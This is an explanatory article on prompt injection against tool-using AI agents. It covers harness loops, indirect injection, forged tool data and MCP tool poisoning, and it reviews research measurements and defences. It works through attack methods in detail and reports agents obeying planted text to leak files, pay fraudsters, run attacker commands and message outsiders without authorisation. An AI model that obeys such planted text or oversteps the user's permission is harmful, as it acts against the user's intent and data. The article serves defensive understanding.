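# Prompt injection in AI agents whose outputs become tool calls

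## How does text that an agent reads become an action?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker writes text that reaches the model and causes it to produce something that whoever set it to work did not want. In 2022, when the attack was named, the usual result was a silly or embarrassing reply. Developers have since connected models to tools that send email, edit files, run commands and make payments, so the result can now be a leaked document or lost money.

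An agent is a language model that ordinary software, called the harness, runs in a loop. The harness builds the model's input, holds the passwords and access keys, carries out the actions the model proposes, and feeds the results back to it. The model only writes text, but the harness acts on that text with the user's permissions. An outsider who can influence what the model writes therefore has some influence over what happens in the user's mailbox or bank account, without breaking into either.

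### What the model reads and what it writes

A language model takes in a sequence of text, called its context, and produces more text. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has only its context to work from. An agent's context comes from several sources. The developer writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes first and might set the assistant's role, tone and limits. The user writes the request. As the work proceeds, the harness adds the model's own earlier outputs and whatever the tools return, which may be an email from a stranger, a web page or a shared file.

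Tool definitions also reach the model as text. For each tool, the developer supplies a name, a short description and a schema, which formally lists the tool's arguments. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company inserts these definitions into the system message in a syntax its models learned in training, and bills for them as input.

When the model's next step needs a tool, it writes a tool call: a piece of structured text with the tool's name and its arguments. The field names differ between providers, but a call to send an email looks roughly like this:

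```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "alice@example.com",
    "subject": "Quarterly report",
    "attachment_id": "file_318"
  }
}
```

At this point no email exists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its guide *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness has to read the call, find the matching function in its own code and run it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) calls the model's output a "tool proposal", which is more accurate than "tool call".

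A proposed tool call can become an action with very little code in between. In OpenAI's sample code, if the call names the weather tool, the code runs the weather function. If it names "send_email", the code runs the mail function with the recipient and body that the model wrote. The code raises an error for any other name and rejects nothing else. Real products often add checks, but if a developer copies only this pattern, the system will run any correctly formatted call to a known tool.

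OpenAI offers a "strict mode", which guarantees only that a call fits the tool's schema. If the schema requires the recipient to be a string of characters, an attacker's address is as valid as Alice's.

Tools also differ a good deal in how much they let the model do. Bouras and colleagues sort coding agents' tools by effect into those that read files, write files and execute commands, and they consider the last group the broadest. An unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install packages, all with the user's privileges. An agent with only a few tools can therefore still have broad access, because one tool that accepts any command may let it use the whole machine.

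### The loop

After the harness has run a call, it adds the result to the context and asks the model for its next output. Anthropic sets out the cycle for developers as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the tool definitions and the user's message.
2. The model responds with one or more tool calls.
3. The harness runs each call and packages the outputs as tool results.
4. The harness sends a new request with the original messages, the model's response and the results.
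5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model stops asking for tools, normally because it has written a final answer.

By default, the model decides when to call a tool and how many calls to make. The appeal of an agent over an ordinary script is that nobody has to write this sequence in advance. But it also means that a sentence in a retrieved page can strongly affect what the agent does, because the page is added to the model's context in step 4, before the model chooses its next action.

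The harness sends the earlier messages again each time it reaches step 4, so a planted sentence that enters the context in the second round is normally still there in the tenth. It can therefore affect the agent later even if it has no effect at first.

The harness labels what it adds. In Anthropic's format, a tool result goes inside a message with the role "user", in a block whose type marks it as a tool result. OpenAI's format gives the result its own type and a reference to the call that produced it. The model can read these labels, but they do not restrict it the way a file permission restricts a program.

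Some tools run on the provider's machines instead of the developer's. Anthropic runs web search and web page retrieval itself, and a single request may trigger several searches before a response comes back. The loop is the same, but the developer's code takes no part in it, so text from a web page can enter the context and shape the next search before that code can inspect it.

### One request, four calls

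*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has a compact notation for all this. A run of an agent is the sequence

X = (U, c1, O1, ..., ct, Ot)

where U is the user's request, c1 is the first tool call, O1 is its result, and so on up to step t. The letter O stands for "observation", the usual word for a tool result in research papers. Each call is a pair: a tool and its arguments.

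The same paper has an example that needs little embellishment. A user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. Suppose that the agent can search files, read files and send email, and that the harness has already put the user's contacts in the context, so that the model has Alice's address. Suppose also that somebody outside the company supplied part of the report and slipped in a sentence requesting that a copy go to an address of their own. If the attack works, the run might go like this:

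| Step | What the model proposes | What the harness executes | What the harness adds to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, O1 | Search files for "quarterly report" | A search of the user's drive | A file name and its identifier, file_318 |
| c2, O2 | Read file_318 | Opening the file | The report's text, including the planted request |
| c3, O3 | Email file_318 to Alice | Sending the message | A confirmation |
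| c4, O4 | Email file_318 to the outside address | Sending the message | A confirmation |

Before the third step, the model's context holds the system prompt, the tool descriptions, U, c1, O1, c2 and O2 in one sequence. This sequence includes two requests to send the report, one from the user and one from the outsider. If the model treats the outsider's request as part of the document's contents, it proposes c3 and finishes. If it treats that request as part of the job, it also proposes c4, possibly in the same response, since one response can contain several calls.

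The call c4 begins as a few lines of structured text, which the harness could still discard without any loss to the company. The text becomes a side effect, meaning a change outside the conversation, when the harness passes the arguments to the mail function and the message goes out. After that, the outsider has the report, whatever the model writes next. In its closing message, the model may well tell the user, truthfully, that it has sent the report to Alice.

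An agent sometimes has to act on what it finds in a document to do what the user asked. In c3, for example, the model took the identifier file_318 from O1 because the user did not know it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* calls this "runtime instantiation", where outside content fills in a detail of something the user requested. It distinguishes this from "authority expansion", where outside content adds an operation, a recipient or an effect that the user did not request. The agent is technically able to email anyone, but authority here means what the user has permitted. Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its legitimate powers on someone else's behalf.

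The paper puts the distinction into a definition. Write Execute(ct) for the fact that call ct really reaches the tool, and Permitted(ct) for the fact that the user's request, together with the legitimate steps so far, covers it. Then

Violation at step t = Execute(ct) and not Permitted(ct)

and an injection has succeeded when untrusted content induced such a violation. In the example c3 is permitted and c4 is not, though retrieved content helped to produce both.

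Under this deliberately narrow definition, the attack fails if the harness refuses to run c4, even if the model read the planted sentence, wrote out a plan to obey it and proposed c4. That is sensible if the concern is the company's report. But a low success rate is a poor measure of how often the model itself went wrong, because a model that often obeys planted instructions can score as well with a strict harness as a model that rarely obeys them can without one.

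### Who attacks whom

People use "prompt injection" loosely, and asking who is attacking whom clears up most of the confusion.

In jailbreaking, a user attacks the model's safety training to make it produce something its maker trained it to refuse. This need not involve an application, document or third party. In direct prompt injection, a user attacks an application by typing text that overrides the developer's instructions. If the application has tools, this can cost money. OpenAI mentions that developers might let a model issue refunds for lost orders, and a customer who talks the assistant into an undeserved refund is attacking the shop. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider attacks the user without interacting with the application, by putting text where the agent is likely to read it. The user unknowingly triggers the attack with a request that leads the agent to read that text,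 as in the case of the quarterly report.

The direct form of prompt injection came first. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a passage from English into French. The passage contained an instruction to disregard the task and output a different phrase, and GPT-3 output the phrase. It did so again when Goodside added a warning that the passage might contain tricks. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the attack in a blog post, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). A Twitter user had used the term in May, but Willison's post brought the term into common use.

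Willison explained that developers were building such services by joining a fixed instruction and whatever the user typed after it into one string of text. He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases in which a program pastes a user's input into a database command and the input contains a command of its own. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the input separately. Willison hoped at first for a similar remedy in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current design.

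Early prompt injections did modest damage. On 15 September 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. Users got it to promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

The term's meaning has since drifted, and Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they were talking about jailbreaking. He calls an attack prompt injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he suggests that many people guess that the term means "injecting prompts" into a model. The two attacks can occur together when an outsider plants text that uses a jailbreaking trick, so they are better distinguished by attacker and victim than by the wording of the text.

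Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that prompt injection had until then mostly meant individuals attacking their own session with a model. They built a test application on OpenAI's models with tools to search, open web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email contained instructions. The model read the email, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to those contacts, where another person's assistant might read it. The demonstration covered the complete path from text to side effect, some time before the products that would make it a practical worry.

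They also tried Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They could steer it with text hidden in a page's code, where the user wouldn't see it. At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a jailbreaking prompt, but it followed the same sort of prompt when it came from a page. Microsoft had evidently designed the safeguard to stop attacks by users.

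These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but gave little evidence of how often it would work. The test application returned prepared content and could not reach any real system. The authors also tested GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, and found the attack very sensitive to context and much weaker inside larger programs. Their observation that a tool meant for reading can also send data still holds. Opening a web address contacts its server, so if the model writes private information into an address on an attacker's server, the attacker receives it. A harness that treats every "read" tool as harmless therefore overlooks some tools that have side effects.

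Some of their other demonstrations, such as getting Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly, involved no unauthorised action. Under the definition in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, these would not count as successful attacks, though a user who acts on the wrong summary is still harmed.

### What the attacker can and cannot touch

A threat model states whom a system trusts and what an attacker can do. In the usual one for indirect injection, the system trusts the user and the developer but not whatever the agent retrieves. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* is typical. It treats the user's request, the tool schemas, the software that checks calls and the software that runs them as trusted, and web pages, emails, documents, search results and responses from other programs as untrusted. The attacker may control part of the text in one or more of these untrusted sources, and may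 delay the harmful call until after several normal steps. The attacker cannot alter the user's request or the harness, or call a tool directly, so they can act only through the model's output.

For coding agents, whether text should be trusted depends on who could have written it. Bouras and colleagues trust the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings, but they distrust configuration files stored in the project because any contributor can edit those. They distrust AGENTS.md for the same reason, even though the harness loads it automatically and its purpose is to instruct the agent.

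The output of the agent's own commands is also untrusted. Bouras and colleagues open with an example in which a developer asks for help with failing tests, and a tampered test file prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the agent should replace it in the source code. The replacement key belongs to the attacker, who can forge login tokens once it is in place. The attack involves no suspicious outside address, and editing source code is a normal task for a coding agent. Because the model reads both trusted and untrusted text, Bouras and colleagues treat every tool call it proposes as an untrusted request, even though the model is working for the user.

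The weak point in the threat model is the word "permitted". It is easy to apply to the quarterly report because the user named one document and one recipient. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* excludes the opposite extreme, in which a user tells the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains and so lets the document's author decide what it does. Many real requests fall between the two. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, on the launch of the company's Atlas browser that October. Stuckey called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem" and advised users against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed." If one of those emails is from a supplier asking for the next invoice to be paid into a new account, paying it could be what the user meant or what an attacker intended.

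## Why can a model not reliably tell instructions from data?

The model receives the supplier's email in the same form as the user's request. Software splits everything in the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the model one long sequence of them. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that a word gets the same embedding whoever wrote it, so "send" in the user's request and "send" in a stranger's email start out as the same numbers. The model also tracks where each word stands in the sequence, but position is only a rough clue to authorship. In later layers, an operation called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones. The model needs this blending to summarise an email, but it also means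 that the model writes a tool call from a blend of everything it has read.

The markers that the harness puts around messages and tool results are tokens too, and they work only because developers have trained the model to respond to them. By contrast, an operating system can mark a region of memory as non-executable, and the processor will then not run its contents as code, whatever they are. An ordinary language model has no equivalent mechanism to stop it from following instructions in a tool result. It has only a learned tendency to ignore them, which can fail on text unlike its training examples.

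Some markers are also easy to forge. If a developer wraps emails in plain-text tags, a sender can type the closing tag so that the rest of the email appears to be outside the tags. A harness can strip such tags from outside text and stop that text from producing the reserved tokens that mark roles. But the model may still follow an instruction inside a correctly marked block.

A model can mistake data for instructions even without an attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, simulated an email client on Microsoft's Phi-3 model. They told the model never to act on requests in emails and asked it for a summary. One email, from a colleague about a team-building event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model called the mail function.

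### The comparison with SQL injection

A small example shows why the remedy for SQL injection works. Suppose a shop's software looks up orders by customer name. A careless programmer pastes the name into the database command:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The database receives one string and uses the quotation marks to work out where the name starts and ends. If somebody enters a name containing a quotation mark and some more SQL, the database reads the extra text as part of the command. That person may then be able to see or delete other people's orders. A parameterised query keeps the two apart:

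```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?"
db.execute(query, [name])
```

The database parses the command first, with a placeholder where the name will go. Parsing fixes what the command does, which is to read one table and keep the rows whose customer column equals a single value. The database then supplies the name as that value, so any SQL in the name is treated only as text to compare with the column.

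The guarantee is that no value can change the structure of the command, but a value can still be wrong or harmful. Someone who enters another customer's name will get that customer's orders unless the program checks who is asking. The original problem also returns if a programmer later pastes the stored name into a different command.

This works because the database never has to understand the name. A developer can give a model one field for the task and another for the document, but both end up in the same context, and the model has to interpret the document to do anything useful with it. To say what a contract requires of a company, for example, the model has to work out what the contract's commands mean and whom they bind. No earlier parsing step fixes what the model will do, because it generates its response token by token with the document in its context. A developer can have the harness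 fix the sequence of tool calls before any outside text arrives, which is closer to a parameterised query. But that constrains the system around the model, and the model can still misread the document.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He had noticed that experienced web security specialists often assumed the two problems were alike, which he considers dangerous because it encourages them to expect a similar fix. He argues that a language model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training the model to prioritise instructions and marking the data are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks.

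He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks designers should assume a language model will remain open to manipulation and should limit what it can do. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also recalls that SQL injection caused about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made it rare, and he fears a repeat as companies build AI into most of their products.

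As David C says, nothing enforces the distinction between instructions and data. Models still make it to some extent, since they respond to role markers, and researchers have tried to measure how well they do so.

### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues proposed the first formal measure in 2024. They treat a model g as taking two inputs, an instruction and some data. Let s be a task, d the data for it, and x a short extra request, called a probe. The separation score compares the model's output when the probe is in the data with its output when the probe is in the instruction:

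sep(g) = average over (s, d, x) of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how much the two output distributions differ. A model that joined its two inputs would receive the same text both times and score zero, while one that carried out the probe only when it appeared in the instruction would score highly.

Nobody can compare every possible output, so a practical test called SEP uses probes with one-word answers that are very unlikely to appear unless the model carries out the probe. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The score is based on the cases in which the word appears when the probe is in the instruction. It is the share of those cases in which the word does not appear when the probe is in the data.

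The study tested nine models on 9,160 such items. With the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message, scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for the small Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, meaning it usually answered the probe wherever it appeared. Larger or newer models often did worse than others in the same family, possibly because weaker models struggle to do two tasks at once.

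The authors then tried to improve the scores. For the seven models other than OpenAI's, the averages were:

| Method | Separation score | Probes answered when in the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best hand-written prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, largely taught the models to separate instructions from data but made them much worse at following legitimate requests. With a good prompt, GPT-4 scored 95.3% on separation without getting worse at following those requests. However, GPT-4 had also helped to write the test, and it still failed on hundreds of items.

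The scores without special measures probably make the models look worse than they were, because the data was in the user's message and developers train models to obey users. Word matching can also make the models look worse. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on a training defence, still uses SEP but adds a language model as a judge, because the answer word can occur inside another word or in a quotation of the probe that the model did not follow. The nine models are also old now, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

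Outputs alone cannot show why a model followed the wrong text. It may have misjudged where the text came from, or judged correctly and followed it anyway. To find out which, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied models whose internal state they could read. They put identical passages of ordinary web text inside five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal state. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could rely only on differences caused by the markers.

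They then applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. On average, the classifier assigned an 85% probability that the model's own reasoning was reasoning. The average was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's text. The style of the passage mattered far more than its label. Text in a user's style also registered mostly as user text when it was marked as a tool result.

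This confusion also predicted successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak a file, success rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but the same study also tested the effect of style experimentally, using an attack that imitated a model's reasoning. Rephrasing the text to remove the imitation but keep the argument reduced average success from 61% to 10%. So models form an internal estimate of who is speaking, but they base it largely on cues that an attacker can copy.

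### When the boundary itself is unclear

Even a model that always knew who wrote each sentence would still have to work out which sentences to act on. If a user tells a coding agent to "do what the ticket says", the agent can't do the job if it treats the ticket purely as information, even though the ticket is outside text. But the user presumably wants the agent to fix the reported bug, not to obey a line at the bottom asking for a copy of the customer database. The ticket's author has no authority to decide where the agent's permission ends, and the user may never have thought about it.

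Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, describe a harder case. A coding agent reads outside text, such as a troubleshooting page, that recommends installing a package that is relevant to the task but malicious. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent the attack, because the agent could treat the recommendation as mere information and still install the package after concluding that it would help. People make the same mistake with advice they find online. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a theoretically perfect model could not resolve such ambiguity without human input. But a developer asked to approve the package may know no more about it than the agent does. An organisation's list of vetted packages would probably help more.

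Abdelnabi, who helped design the separation measure, now thinks the distinction between instructions and data is inadequate for agents. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is real, and an agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore the true ones.

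They tested this with 4,200 pairs of business emails. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. They tried each email with a user who wanted only a summary and with a user who wanted replies sent, so the same email called for different behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, sent a reply in over 97% of cases when the user wanted one. It also sent a reply in about half of cases when the user wanted only a summary. The system prompt may have contributed, since it told the assistant to act without asking whenever sending was appropriate.

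Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 largely avoided this difficulty, sending an unwanted reply in only 0.67% of cases on a sample of these scenarios. It did much worse when an attacking model could revise the emails over several rounds. The attacker most often succeeded by inventing an earlier message from the user and quoting it in the thread. An agent could know that a quotation in an incoming email is not the user speaking, so this failure does not show that the boundary between instructions and data is unclear in principle.

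Another of their experiments involved no deception. A colleague's email asked the agent to do something the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and also to message an outside contact, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed sign-off, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%, respectively. At least in this setting, most of the ambiguity arose because the user had not stated that requirement.

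### What the impossibility claims establish

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also offer a short proof that some mistakes are unavoidable. Take two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the supplier's email about a new bank account is genuine. In the other, a fraudster has sent the same email. Let p be the probability that the agent pays. It has to be the same in both situations, so

P(pays the fraudster) + P(refuses the real supplier) = p + (1 − p) = 1

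and at least one of these errors has a probability of 50% or more. The argument is sound, and it applies equally to a human clerk. Its force depends on whether such pairs exist in a given workplace, which the authors say the theorem does not establish. A call to the supplier's known telephone number, for example, could tell the two situations apart.

Pant and colleagues make a claim about language models specifically. They define a property called semantic-faithful control. It requires that inputs with the same meaning lead to the same decisions about matters such as refusals and tool calls, however somebody words or encodes them. They then argue that a model cannot perfectly recover who wrote a text from its internal representations. With equal amounts of trusted and untrusted text, the lowest possible error rate is

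½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the distance between the two sets of representations, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. Untrusted text also feeds into the calculation behind each tool call, and training can cover only some of the endless ways to phrase a request. They conclude that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such a model.

The argument gives a good reason not to treat training as a guarantee, but its premises do not support its stronger conclusion. Instructions and data share individual words because they use the same vocabulary, but the proof has to assume that they also overlap in the deeper representations that take context into account. A more serious problem is that the proof moves from "training does not guarantee correct behaviour on this wording" to "the model behaves incorrectly on some wording", which does not follow. The property used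 in the proof also differs from resistance to injection, since a model that obeyed every planted request, however phrased, would satisfy it. Finally, the argument leaves out systems in which software outside the model authorises the tool calls.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a narrower result about wrappers that rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. If a wrapper gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly at the threshold of what counts as unsafe, so it cannot make every output safe. The result does not apply to filters that can reject prompts or to changes to the model itself.

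Karpowicz's impossibility theorem is also often mentioned in this debate, but it concerns hallucination, where a model produces false or unsupported statements. The blogger manveerc, in *The Prompt Injection Problem*, cites it as support for the view that manipulation is mathematically certain. In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) treats a model's internal components as competing sources of knowledge. He argues that, under certain conditions, no way of combining them can at the same time report their knowledge truthfully, avoid adding unwarranted confidence, keep every relevant component involved and give the best available answer.

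None of these conditions involves an attacker or distinguishes trusted from untrusted text, and the theorem does not show that the resulting answer is false. In the version closest to a real model, the excess confidence depends on how the analyst divides the model into components, and it can change while the output stays the same. The theorem therefore does not show whether an outsider can make an agent send an email.

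### Whether the problem is manageable

Many who doubt that a complete solution exists still expect to limit the harm. David C advises developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to distrust any product that claims to stop them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect that fully autonomous agents will always face a trade-off between doing too much and doing too little, but they do not consider defences futile. Zverev and colleagues hoped for new model architectures. Xiang and colleagues are more optimistic about models that make one narrow decision from structured input, because such models can resist manipulation more easily than models that must handle any text on any task.

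An opinion article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that injection cannot be solved at the input but is "survivable" if ordinary code checks each action. In its example, an agent proposes to approve a $1.2 million invoice, and the code rejects the proposal because the invoice exceeds the $50,000 limit, regardless of why the agent proposed it. But the example policy requires human approval only above $10,000, so a dishonest supplier on the approved list could still plant a request to approve a false $9,000 invoice.

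## By which routes can outside text steer an agent?

Sorting attacks by what the attacker changes is useful because a defence that stops one kind may do nothing about another. For example, a supplier who plants a request to approve a false invoice wants the agent to take an extra action. A fraudster who changes the account number on a real invoice only needs the agent to make the payment the user asked for, which then goes to the wrong account.

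Outside text can change which tools run, the values passed to them, the descriptions the model uses to choose tools, or the information the agent keeps for later. Girrens and Wang (2026) discuss all four in *SPA*, a design for agents that remember things between requests, and treat stored information mainly as a way of delaying the other attacks. The routes overlap, and one piece of text can use several.

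### Changing which tools run

Control flow means which tools run and in what order. The planted sentence in the quarterly report changed it by adding a call that sent the second email. This is the best-known form of the attack, and the extra call at least leaves a trace that somebody can find later.

Outside text can also lead an agent to skip a tool call. Suppose a company's agent normally looks up new suppliers in a register before paying them, and an email thread contains a false note that the finance team has already done so. If the agent relies on the note, it skips the lookup, and the log shows only a payment that the user wanted.

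Outside text can also steer an agent by changing only the order of its tool calls. If the same email claims that the payment is due within minutes and that the lookup can follow, the agent may make both calls but do the lookup too late to stop the payment.

### Changing the values

Data flow means which values pass into the tools. Girrens and Wang use the example of an invoice from a company called Acme. If a user asks an agent to pay it, the whole job might come down to two calls:

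```python
invoice = read_invoice("Acme, October")
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.total)
```

Now suppose that a fraudster has replaced the account number on the invoice before the agent reads it.

| | Genuine invoice | Altered invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Account on the invoice | Acme's | The fraudster's |
| Total on the invoice | $4,200 | $4,200 |
| First call | Read the invoice | Read the invoice |
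| Second call | Pay $4,200 to Acme's account | Pay $4,200 to the fraudster's account |

The altered invoice has an account number where invoices normally have one, and the user's request gives the agent a reason to use it. Because the invoice contains no instruction to the agent, a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still pay the fraudster. So would a system that chose both calls before the invoice arrived, because the calls are the right ones. A spending limit of $4,200 or more wouldn't stop the payment either.

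The agent can catch the fraud only by checking the invoice against another source, such as the account number Acme gave when it first became a supplier. A human clerk needs the same check, and criminals were altering invoices long before AI agents existed.

Agents constantly take values from outside text for good reasons. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026), a paper on checking where an agent's actions go, gives the example of a user who wants a report sent to the address in the meeting notes. A rule that refuses every address found only in a document would block this legitimate request too. *SPILLWAY* therefore lets a second model reconsider some refused calls. In a test without the paper's filter for suspicious text, that model approved a transfer to an attacker's account when the user's task was to pay a bill.

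### Forging the data that the agent trusts

An agent can partly protect itself by checking where a value came from. For example, it might accept account details only from emails whose sender field shows Acme's address. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) attacked this kind of check in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. Their attack is narrower than the altered-invoice attack because it makes the model mistake an outsider's text for information that the tool supplied.

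They divide the data in an agent's context into two parts. Let T be the trusted data, which tools generate, such as the sender's address recorded by the mail service. Let U be the untrusted data, such as the subject and body of the email. With I for the legitimate instructions and a for the attacker's text, an ordinary instruction injection has roughly this effect:

model(I, T, U + a) ≈ model(I + a, T, U)

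The attacker writes in the body of an email, but the model responds almost as if the text were part of its instructions. In agent data injection, the model responds as if the text were part of the trusted data:

model(I, T, U + a) ≈ model(I, T + a, U)

The attacker writes an email whose body contains text that looks like the end of that email and the start of another from Alice. The mail tool correctly returns one email, but the model reads it as two and takes the second to be from Alice.

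Ordinary programs prevent this by escaping, which means marking any quotation marks or brackets in the body so that programs treat them as plain text. A language model infers structure from likelihood, so it can treat these characters as structure even when they are marked. When Choi and colleagues replaced the quotation marks in their forged records with an unrelated symbol, the forgeries worked on GPT-5.2 almost as often.

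They demonstrated three attacks on real agents:

- **A false button.** Web agents often give the model a simplified page in which every button has a number. The attacker writes a product review that looks partly like an entry for a "Read More" button, with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. A user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to read more of them, and the harness clicks "Buy Now". This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which uses random identifiers that an attacker can't easily guess.
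- **A false author.** A programmer tells a coding agent to apply only the fix that a project's maintainer recommends on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The attacker posts a comment that seems to contain a second comment, written by the maintainer and recommending a command. The agent runs the command on the programmer's machine.
- **A false history.** The attacker submits a malicious change to a project's code. The accompanying description contains a forged record of the agent fetching the change and finding harmless code. The agent concludes that it has already reviewed the change and accepts it into the project.

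The last two attacks worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The false history also shows how the routes overlap, since the forged data makes the agent skip a call the user wanted, the one that reads the real code.

By default, all three coding agents ask for approval before running a command. But they also show the user the model's reasons, which repeat the false information, so a user might well approve a command that seems to come from the maintainer. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation without specifying which element it was about to click.

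Choi and colleagues built 157 test cases from emails, calendar entries, GitHub comments, web pages and similar material to measure how often models misread forged records. They asked six models simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. When the data was in JSON, the bracketed format of the earlier email call, the models returned the attacker's value in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks. For web pages, the rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. Forged JSON fields that did not add up to a complete record succeeded less often, in 11.8% to 20.0% of attacks.

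These questions test reading, not action. For whole agents, the team used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, chat, banking and travel tasks. They took 96 user tasks, wrote 108 data injections and compared them with the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injections. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. With no added protection, 0.2% of the instruction injections succeeded, against 49.1% of the data injections. Most of the protections they added did little to close the gap:

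| Added protection | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| A filter for malicious instructions in incoming text | 50.0% |
| A second model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| A plan made before outside text arrives | 40.7% |
| Random tags on the names of data fields | 28.7% |
| A separate model to read untrusted text | 25.0% |
| Rules that restrict tool calls | 22.2% |
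| Strict tracking of where each value came from | 0% |

At most 0.7% of the instruction injections succeeded against any of these protections. The filter flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections, which contain no suspicious instruction for it to find. Strict tracking stopped all the data injections but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

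The comparison probably exaggerates how much more dangerous data injection is. The instruction injections came from a public benchmark, and model developers have had time to train against attacks like them. The data injections were new and were written by people who knew exactly how the agent formatted its data. Some produced only a wrong answer, for example by adding a false transaction to a list that the user wanted totalled, so the 49.1% is not the share of attacks that caused an unauthorised payment or message. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model can become very resistant to planted instructions while remaining easy to mislead about facts.

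### Changing the tool descriptions

The tool definitions in a model's context are also text that somebody wrote. They are about as trustworthy as the rest of the product if the agent's developer wrote them, but many agents now get them from strangers.

The usual channel is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside services. According to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*, Anthropic released it in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. By the end of 2025, more than 10,000 public MCP servers were active, up from about 100 at launch.

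An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as ones for searching a company's files or creating calendar entries. When an agent's harness connects to a server, it requests a list of the available tools. The server returns their names, descriptions and schemas, which the harness normally adds to the model's context alongside those of existing tools. When the model proposes a call to one of the server's tools, the harness sends the call to the server.

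Whoever runs the server can therefore put text in front of the model before the agent calls any tool. Security researchers call this attack tool poisoning. Suppose a user installs a currency converter from an unknown publisher. Most of its description explains how to convert currencies, but one line claims that company policy requires the agent to copy every payment confirmation to a certain address. The next day the user asks the agent to pay Acme in dollars. The payment requires no conversion, so the converter never runs, but its description is still in the context. If the agent follows that line, it pays Acme with the company's normal payment tool and then sends the confirmation to the attacker with the normal mail tool.

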